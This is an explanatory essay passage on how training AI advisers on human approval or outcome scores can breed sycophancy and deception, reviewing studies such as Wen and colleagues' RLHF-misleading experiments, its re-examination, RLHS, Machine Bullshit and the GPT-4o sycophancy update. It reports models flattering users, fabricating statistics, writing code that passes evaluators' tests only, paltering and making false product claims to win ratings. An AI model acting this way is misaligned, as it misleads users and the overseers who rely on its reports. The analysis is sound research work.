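Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human ratings could be a cause. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training, in which people had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a model of the form

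P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much raters care about the feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A weight of 0.24 on one feature, with everything else equal, raises A's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 percent.

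Each feature had an effect of at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3 percent of held-out preferences, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Agreement can be the right response, however, as when a user correctly says that a treaty has lapsed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers then subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one.

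They examined three datasets. HH-RLHF, which includes the data Sharma and colleagues used, contains choices by crowd workers who imagined they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by the public on a site for comparing models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. The table shows the margin in favour of agreement, in percentage points.

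| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is modest, and in two of the datasets much of it comes from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably conclude that this weakens the claim that people reward flattery in all cases. But the margin in Chatbot Arena was largest when users made invalid moral claims. The exact size of that margin is uncertain, because the researchers excluded only groups with 100 or fewer comparisons, and the figure for a group slightly larger than that could still be off by about 13 points. The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that the preference depends heavily on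 who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

This pattern is discouraging for mediation. The parties to a dispute often disagree about who behaved badly and what is fair, so their claims are largely moral or interpersonal. A party rating an adviser's view of their own dispute is also probably more like a Chatbot Arena voter than a disinterested annotator.

### Experiments on flattering advice

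*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot took the participant's side about as often as commercial models do for half of them, and less often for the other half.

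Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9 percent higher and their intention to use it again 13 percent higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study. In a negotiation, advice like this would make a party less willing to compromise and more satisfied with its adviser.

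Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to flatter, mildly or strongly. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right final answer on 81.9 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 percent for the strong flatterer. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

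Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary version. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, because their flattering chatbot behaved much like an ordinary commercial model. It may also mean that ordinary models already agree about as much as people like. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that ratings of advice on personal and work conflicts improved with moderate validation but fell when flattery became excessive.

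People therefore notice and dislike gross flattery, which gives some protection against the worst cases, but they are less likely to object to an adviser who agrees a little too often. Naveed and Fain's experiment can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because it measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder, and participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. If so, making a candid model more polite could fix part of the problem. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on their emails. The final emails were about equally good, so the least popular version was no less useful for that task.

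### Expertise, time and evidence

Thinking carefully does not reliably stop people from overrating confident advice. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed to have a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser than other people did. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Reflective raters might therefore do better on geopolitical advice, where little is certain. The effects that Cheng and colleagues found persisted among participants who were familiar with AI, and regardless of whether participants were told that the advice came from a person or from an AI.

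Careful checking does help. Hosking and colleagues caught errors that their crowd workers missed, but the two groups differed in knowledge and motivation as well as care, so it isn't clear how much extra time alone would help. None of these experiments varied only the rating time, or tested whether showing raters the sources behind an AI's answer reduces the bias.

The remedy with the best evidence is to give people the adviser's record. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, some participants could give up a lottery ticket to learn how accurate the advice on the next photograph was. Among those who did, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they followed the advice. Those who never checked moved 83 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 42 percent of the way towards an unconfident one's. Participants chose whether to check, so those who did may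 have been more sceptical to begin with. Only 35 percent of people with a confident adviser ever checked, compared with 53 percent of those with an unconfident one, which is a reason to make checking routine instead of leaving it to the rater.

Warnings seem less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. People's ratings of an adviser can therefore become more accurate while the adviser sways them as much as before.

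## What training on human approval does to a model's advice

The biases in people's ratings look modest, at most about 6 percentage points per feature in Sharma and colleagues' data. But a reward model learns these biases as part of the score, so training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-constant behavior in the model.

Suppose a model can give a minister either of two equally good answers, and raters prefer the one that agrees with the minister 56 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the agreeable answer 0.24 higher. If λ, the setting that limits how far RLHF moves a model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training now gives the agreeable one 92 percent of the time. If the candid answer is somewhat better, and raters give it enough credit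 to cut the gap to 0.14, the model still agrees with the minister 80 percent of the time.

People will usually notice when a trained answer exploits a quirk of the reward model alone. Answers that also fool the people checking them are a bigger problem. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when graders see only part of what is going on. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and the best-known experiment on that question has turned out to be weaker evidence than it first seemed.

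### Wrong answers that win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after its training. In a reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 experienced readers and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each of the model's programs and could run their own tests on it. The team paid more for correct verdicts.

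Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The table gives the results in percent.

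| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The paper's headline figures, 24.1 and 18.3 percent, are the rises in percentage points in the first and last rows. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If correctness stayed level there, the approval and error figures imply that evaluators also rejected more of the right answers than before.

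The evaluators were as careful after the model's training as before it. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual evaluators got worse, 71 percent of them in the first setting and 90 percent in the last.

Like the untrained model, the trained reading model invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also kept to a single line of argument, whereas the untrained model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted to the other. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test its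 evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's version failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy improved, and approval of wrong answers grew much less than under the flawed rewards. They therefore attributed the misleading answers to the rewards rather than to reinforcement learning in general. They also found that a probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted faults in another model's code did little better than chance on their models.

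### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran Wen and colleagues' reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code. They got the same curves, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

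The code turned out to cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions to compare, and it judged that about 88 percent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In most cases, the model answering the question could only guess and then defend its guess.

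The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward correctness only by learning what correct answers tend to sound like. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the training inputs without a passage, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the token limit encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

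They then repaired the reading experiment by giving the whole story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not take in that much text, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

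This is strong evidence against the result in one of the three settings and weaker evidence against the results in the other two. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment, which produced the two headline figures. They do point out that the task-specific reward model never saw the story either. Their academic computing budget was limited, and each run took eight large graphics processors about three days. They also recruited no human evaluators, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would approve after the repaired training.

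They also defined failure more strictly, as rising reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rises without a matching gain in accuracy. A model that stayed near chance while its reward climbed would still fit that claim, so the run with shortened stories doesn't refute it.

Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the re-examination, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design and that they had never prompted or directly rewarded deception. They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long documents, and added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

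The reply is a reasonable defence of a deliberately weak grader, but it fits poorly with the original paper's claim that the problem arises from "standard, innocuous practices". The human evaluators could at least consult the passage, and before training they caught more than half of the wrong answers. A reward model without the story cannot check answers against it. Fluri has since co-written Gupta, Nutter and colleagues' *Position* (2026), which argues that many studies of AI misalignment need stronger evidence before they can support safety decisions.

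When neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to find the right answer, training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. This situation is unusual in a reading test but fairly common in strategic advice, where the adviser may lack classified reports and the grader can't see the future. Giving the model and the grader the full text fixed the problem for reading. Some advice can be improved in the same way, by giving raters the documents the model used, but raters can't learn from any document how a rival government will respond.

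Chandna and colleagues say it is clearly true in theory that models have a general incentive to mislead raters, and that this incentive has already affected products trained on users' feedback. They question how strongly it operates when developers use paid annotators, as standard RLHF does.

### Ratings given before the consequences

Unlike annotators, users have to live with their decisions, but they usually rate an adviser before finding out how the decision went. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this timing problem in *RLHS* (2025), using simulated shops, restaurants and course catalogues. In the shop, a user wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and chooses among three options. The chatbot can see a table of features, but the user must ask about them.

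The true utility of the user's choice is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product that has it, utility is the lowest price at which the user could have got the feature, divided by the price paid. Suppose the shop's table doesn't say whether the cheapest television has an 8K screen, and the real chance is p. If it is the only possible match, the expected utility of buying it is

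p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

With p at 30 percent this is −0.4, so the user should buy nothing. But an immediate rating depends on what the user believes. If the user thinks the television has the screen with probability b, the purchase seems to be worth 2b − 1. The chatbot can raise b to 1 by claiming that the television has the screen, so the purchase seems to be worth 1 and the satisfied user gives a high rating. A rating made after the user learns the truth depends on p, which the chatbot's claims can't change.

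Liang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on immediate ratings and on ratings given in hindsight. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, played the users and supplied about 10,000 comparisons for each setting. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In the second method, which they call hindsight simulation, the simulated user gave a rating only after making a choice and learning something about how it had turned out. Satisfaction and utility then rose together.

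The researchers also tested the trained models on 200 real people recruited online. Participants chatted with a model, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
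| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to choose one model over the other. Among users of the model trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so it was almost useless for judging whether the advice had helped.

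The training feedback came from a language model, not from people, so the study can't show how strongly real users' ratings would push a model the same way. The chats were also scripted, and participants chose what to ask about from a short menu. The comparison of the two models is still sound because real people used both under the same conditions.

Hindsight simulation is harder to apply to strategic advice. In the shop example, a table records whether the television has the screen the customer wants, so the simulated outcome is correct. To simulate what follows a trade embargo, a model would have to forecast it. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't reward the adviser for deceiving, because the simulator works out the consequences without using the adviser's claims. That seems right about deception, but an adviser trained this way would still learn to recommend whatever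 the simulator wrongly expects to succeed. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that long, multi-stage situations will need a more adaptive method.

### Claims that outrun the model's beliefs

A model trained on immediate ratings might make false claims because training has made its internal estimates of the facts less accurate, or because its statements no longer match those estimates. The same team tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to truth.

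They used the shop again and varied the chatbot's information about the cheapest product. Its table listed the feature the user wanted as present, listed it as missing, or left the entry blank. Before training, the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases when the entry was blank and 11.8 percent when the feature was listed as missing. After training on immediate satisfaction, these rates were 84.5 and 67.9 percent. The increase was larger when the information was unavailable, which is the more common situation for someone advising on policy.

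To estimate what the model believed, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability p it gave to "true". They then compared p with whether the chatbot had claimed the feature to the user, recorded as y = 1 or 0. Their index of indifference to truth is

1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting what it knew.

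The trained model made unqualified claims more often, especially when its own estimate was low, which is evidence of overconfidence. The experiment counted claims, not stated probabilities, so it doesn't show whether an adviser that has to give a percentage would inflate it as much. Asking the model separately for a probability may recover information that its advice leaves out. In this experiment, its multiple-choice answers stayed closer to the facts than its sales talk.

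The training also changed how the chatbot misled people. The researchers used a language model to label several kinds of misleading text, including paltering, which means making true statements that leave a false impression. For example, a chatbot might tell an investor that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning its high risk. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. Paltering became more frequent and more harmful after training. It was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the user's utility before training and 0.89 afterwards.

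These labels are less reliable than the counts of false claims, because the people the researchers asked to label the same texts hardly agreed with one another. The four kinds of misleading text that the team tracked rose by 27 to 58 percent in the shopping task but by only 4 to 10 percent on two broader tests, one of them about politics. Because the models came from the earlier shopping experiment, which used simulated ratings, the study does not independently replicate it.

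### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It released an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that the updated model had aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. An adviser that did this to one side in a dispute would make a settlement harder to reach.

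OpenAI traced the problem partly to the update's new reward signal, which used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's account, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adding this signal weakened the primary one, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

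A small change in how reward signals are weighted can suddenly change a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. Training favours the candid answer when w is below about 43 percent and the flattering one when w is above it.

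*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release missed the model's sycophancy, and that its testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not mention it. Some testers still felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. Those tests, much like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, measured immediate approval, so they were likely to favour a model that training had made more pleasing.

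The OpenAI case is good evidence that training on users' approval can affect a real product, because it doesn't depend on simulated users or a small model. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described the new signal as one contributor among others. The company also had reasons to prefer an explanation that pointed to a problem it could fix. It promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more guardrails for honesty.

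Later studies suggest that the pressure to agree is still there. Meta's 2026 analysis found at least a slight preference for agreement in all three of its rating datasets. In Naveed and Fain's test, GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, gave up correct answers under repeated pushing much less often when it was told to put accuracy first, so without that instruction it often gave in when it could have kept the correct answer.

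## Grading strategic decisions by their results

A model can persuade a minister that an embargo is a good idea, but persuasion won't make the embargo work. This is a reason to grade decisions by their results instead of by approval. Doing so can work if the reward reflects the full gain or loss and the developer can average over many independent cases. Strategic decisions often fail to meet these conditions, and some of the resulting errors do not shrink with more data. One such error occurs when graders know how a decision turned out and judge the reasoning behind it by that outcome.

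### Outcome bias in people

Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Counting only years of life, he can expect to live 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it.

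The students knew these odds whichever result they read about. They rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The true effect may have been larger, because many students said they remembered their answer to the matching case and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey stated the odds because a result can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death makes it somewhat more likely that the surgeon overlooked a warning sign. If the judge already has all the surgeon's information, the death provides no further evidence about the decision.

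One experiment used bets settled on a fair roulette wheel, so the result could not reflect information that the decision-maker had and the raters lacked. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated taking the bet at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated the choice at 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even the result of the option he turned down affected the rating. In other experiments, participants rated decision-makers as more competent after good results, or were more willing to let them decide on their behalf. A government that renews its advisers' contracts based on recent results could make the same mistake.

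Aiyer, Kam and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists only this replication.

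In the original study, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether results should affect the ratings, and seven said they should not. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, most people thought results should affect the ratings, and only 44 said they probably or definitely should not. Those 44 still rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher, though with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. So telling graders to ignore the result may not be enough. The replication used a single medical case, which may partly explain why its effects were larger than the original ones. Everyone in it learned a result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

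Hindsight bias is a related error in which people who know a result overestimate how predictable it was. In an internet study of the 2012 London Olympics, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that people's evaluations of the decision depended independently on how successful they thought the Games had been and how foreseeable they thought that success was. Correcting a grader's estimate of the odds would therefore not necessarily remove outcome bias.

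### Outcome bias in model graders

In the closest tests of language models, the models imitate people rather than grade decisions themselves. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the survey answers of about 2,000 people and had it predict how each person would answer further questions. One question was a version of the surgery case in which the operation that succeeded was the riskier one. The real people showed outcome bias in both survey rounds. The simulated people all rated the decision favourably, with no significant difference between success and failure.

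If a model's ratings of medical decisions change little with the result, this may show trust in doctors more than good judgment. Only 4 percent of the simulated people refused a risky vaccine that about 45 percent of the real people refused. If a model rates nearly every medical decision as correct, its ratings have little room to vary.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the same case on six other models. Three DeepSeek models and Qwen 2.5 Max showed outcome bias, while Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b did not. A model imitating people should show the bias if people do, so these results don't show how the same models would grade. A developer can test this by giving the grader the same memo twice, once with a good result and once with a bad one, and comparing the scores.

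Model judges show a related fault in mathematics and logic. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among judges' biases, meaning that a judge may overlook errors in the reasoning when the final answer is correct. A judge could likewise overlook poor reasoning in a strategic memo that happened to recommend what worked.

### Noise and bias in outcome rewards

Suppose an adviser recommends a gamble that gains 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. Its average result is

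0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so doing nothing, which gains and loses nothing, is better. Yet the gamble beats doing nothing in 90 percent of single cases.

A reward equal to the actual gain or loss is noisy but correct on average. A single result has a standard deviation of 6.3, and the average over n independent cases has a standard deviation of 6.3/√n, so with enough cases the average settles near −1.1. A reward that records only success or failure settles near a 90 percent success rate, which makes the gamble look excellent. The table shows the chance that the gamble looks better than doing nothing under each method. Under the second method, the gamble looks better if it succeeds in more than half of the cases.

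| Independent cases | Reward is the gain or loss | Reward is success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2% | over 99.9% |

More data corrects the first method's errors but increases confidence in the second method's wrong results. Measures such as the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, or of military operations that met their objective, have the second method's problem when failures do much more harm than successes do good.

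Human ratings have a milder form of this problem, because a rating scale has a lowest mark and so can't fully reflect a large loss. Suppose raters gave the gamble 1.81 after every win, as Aiyer and colleagues' participants did for the physician, and the lowest mark, −3, after every loss. With a 90% chance of winning, the gamble's average rating would be 1.33. If raters always gave doing nothing a 1, meaning that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, training would favour the gamble, because a loss of 20 needs a much lower mark than the scale allows.

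The training algorithm can introduce the same bias even when the developer records gains and losses in full. Standard GRPO, the algorithm that made forecasters overconfident, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts recommend the gamble and four recommend doing nothing, and all are scored against the same event. After a win, the gambles are 0.5 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.5, so they score +1. After a loss, they are 10 below the average and the standard deviation is 10, so they score −1. The gamble's average score is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training makes it more common. Capping large losses to keep training stable also makes the gamble more common in this example if the cap is below 9.

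Training data can miss rare disasters even when the reward is correct. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in each case, a sample of 100 independent cases will contain none 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A strategy that normally gains 1 but loses 500 in a disaster averages about −4 per case, yet in those samples it gains 1 every time. This is noise, because the average over many such samples would be right. But a developer usually has one sample, and training longer on it will not reveal a disaster that it does not contain. It takes about 300 independent cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

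The outcomes of strategic decisions are also rarely independent. If a financial crisis has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and ruins every decision made that year, then 100 decisions spread evenly over ten years will include no crisis years about 90 percent of the time. The way records are collected can also leave out losses. A collection of past strategies drawn only from companies that still exist will omit the strategies that bankrupted their owners, and collecting more records the same way would not fix this.

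The last problem is that some costs arrive after the decision is graded. Suppose a navy saves 1 unit of money a year by cancelling maintenance and then pays 15 in the tenth year to replace its ships. Over ten years it loses 5, but a grader who checks after two years records a gain of 2. Grading thousands of similar cases after two years would not correct the error, because they would show the same gain. The developer could subtract an estimate of the damage done so far, but for most strategies that estimate is itself a long-range forecast.

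### Grading the reasoning instead

The usual alternative to outcome feedback, which scores only the result, is process feedback, which scores the steps of the reasoning. Process feedback fits the standard that Baron and Hershey defend, because the grader can ask whether the decision was good given what the adviser knew. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents olympiad mathematics problems on which models reached correct answers through faulty steps, and argues that outcome-based training hides such faults. With strategic decisions, as with forecasts, luck makes results an even poorer guide to the quality of the reasoning.

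A developer can hide the result from the grader to prevent outcome bias. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models reason about images containing text, does this by deleting the final answer before a model judges the reasoning. Hiding the outcome of a historical decision is harder, because a model may have learned it during training. *Seeing the goal, missing the truth* describes a case in which GPT-5 scored the tone of an April 2023 transcript from First Republic Bank, which failed on 1 May. GPT-5 gave it a mildly positive 0.3 when it had only the transcript. When the researchers also told it what the scores were for, it gave −0.55 and cited the bank's later failure in its reasoning. As with forecasting questions, a developer would need cases from after the grader's training data ends, and few of those decisions have known consequences yet.

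Process feedback also relies again on a grader who can be fooled. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking its final answer, so a weak grader may be worse at grading the process than at grading the result. In an experiment in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model judge compared systems that advise on a sequence of interventions and ranked highest the system whose advice had the worst outcomes. That system recommended too many interventions in long, confident prose. The experiment used one type of judge on one task, and the researchers defined the outcome measure themselves, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

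Process feedback works better when the judge has to check the reasoning against evidence from outside the text. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trained models to explain chess moves and gave the judges analysis from a chess engine. Three judges from different companies agreed that the new training method produced better reasoning. Chess engines are far stronger than any human player, so the judges could rely on their analysis. Nothing comparable exists for trade policy. Without outside evidence, a judge's opinion may serve as both the reward and the test of whether training worked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this circular when the judge used for training and the judge used for testing come from the same model family.

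Hiding results from the grader also removes a check on deception. Baron and Hershey say that results are especially useful when decision-makers have reason to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A model trained to win high scores for its reasoning has a similar incentive, since a persuasive but misleading memo may score higher than a candid one. A bad result would sometimes reveal that the memo was misleading.

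One compromise is to have a grader score the reasoning in each memo before the result is known, then check over many cases whether high-scoring memos led to better results. Outcome bias can't affect the scores, and the later comparison tests the grader's judgment if there are enough cases for luck to average out.

### Scoring the forecasts inside a decision

Most recommendations depend on probabilities, which a developer can score separately. The gamble above is worth taking only if it wins more than 20 times in 21, or about 95 percent of the time. An adviser who believes it wins 97 percent of the time expects a gain of 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 and recommends it. The mistake is therefore in the forecast, and a developer can eventually detect it with a proper scoring rule.

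Scoring the forecasts takes at least as much data as averaging the results. If the true chance of winning is 90 percent, the 97 percent forecast has an expected Brier loss only 0.0049 higher than an accurate one. An evaluator needs about 300 outcomes for that difference to reach two standard errors. By the same test, an evaluator who averages the gains and losses needs about 130 outcomes to show that the gamble loses money.

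Scoring forecasts is more useful when decisions don't repeat. The consequences of an embargo and a peace offer are hard to put on one scale, but the adviser's probabilities about both can go into one record. Some of those forecasts also resolve early. An adviser who recommends an embargo might predict that the target country's machinery imports will fall by a third within six months, which can be checked long before anyone knows whether the embargo changed the country's policy.

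If the questions are clear, the score does not depend on how convincing the memo is, so this remedy doesn't add a grader who can be fooled. But an adviser that chooses its own questions can predict many easy things accurately and leave out the doubtful assumption on which its recommendation depends. Even a full set of accurate forecasts can't settle whether a loss of 20 is worth risking, because that depends on what the government values.

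### Simulations and war games

A simulator lets the developer run the same decision thousands of times. In 10,000 runs, a disaster with a 1 percent chance will occur about 100 times, and the developer can also run the option the adviser rejected. Long horizons are also less of a problem, because simulating ten years may take only seconds.

Running a simulation many times averages out the noise but doesn't correct the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator gives the gamble a 4 percent chance of losing when the real chance is 10 percent. Its average result in the simulator is 0.96 − 0.04 × 20 = +0.16, and 10,000 runs estimate that figure with a standard error of about 0.04. The real average is 0.90 − 0.10 × 20 = −1.10, so the developer gets a precise estimate with the wrong sign. A disaster that the designers didn't think of will never happen in the simulation, however many times it runs.

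Training in the simulator makes this worse because it rewards strategies that the simulator overrates, just as the noisy grader in the best-of-1,000 example favoured overrated answers.

Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules are complete, so a simulated game is a real game. There are no such rules for how a rival government will react to an ultimatum. If a simulated rival gives in to threats more often than a real one would, an AI adviser trained against it will learn to recommend threats.

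In a war game, people play the rival governments, and they can try moves that no programmer anticipated. But a game may take days, so a developer can't run enough games to see rare events. Umpires usually decide what happens when the rules don't cover a move, and a confident argument may sway them as it does other graders. Using language models as the players and umpires would make it practical to run thousands of games, but the adviser might then learn what persuades those models.

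A developer can limit how much an AI adviser exploits a simulator's errors by training it in several simulators built by different teams and testing it in another that it has never seen. A strategy that exploits an error in one simulator should do worse in the others. But if every team overestimates how easily rivals are frightened, the adviser's threats will still pass the test.

### Estimating the option not taken

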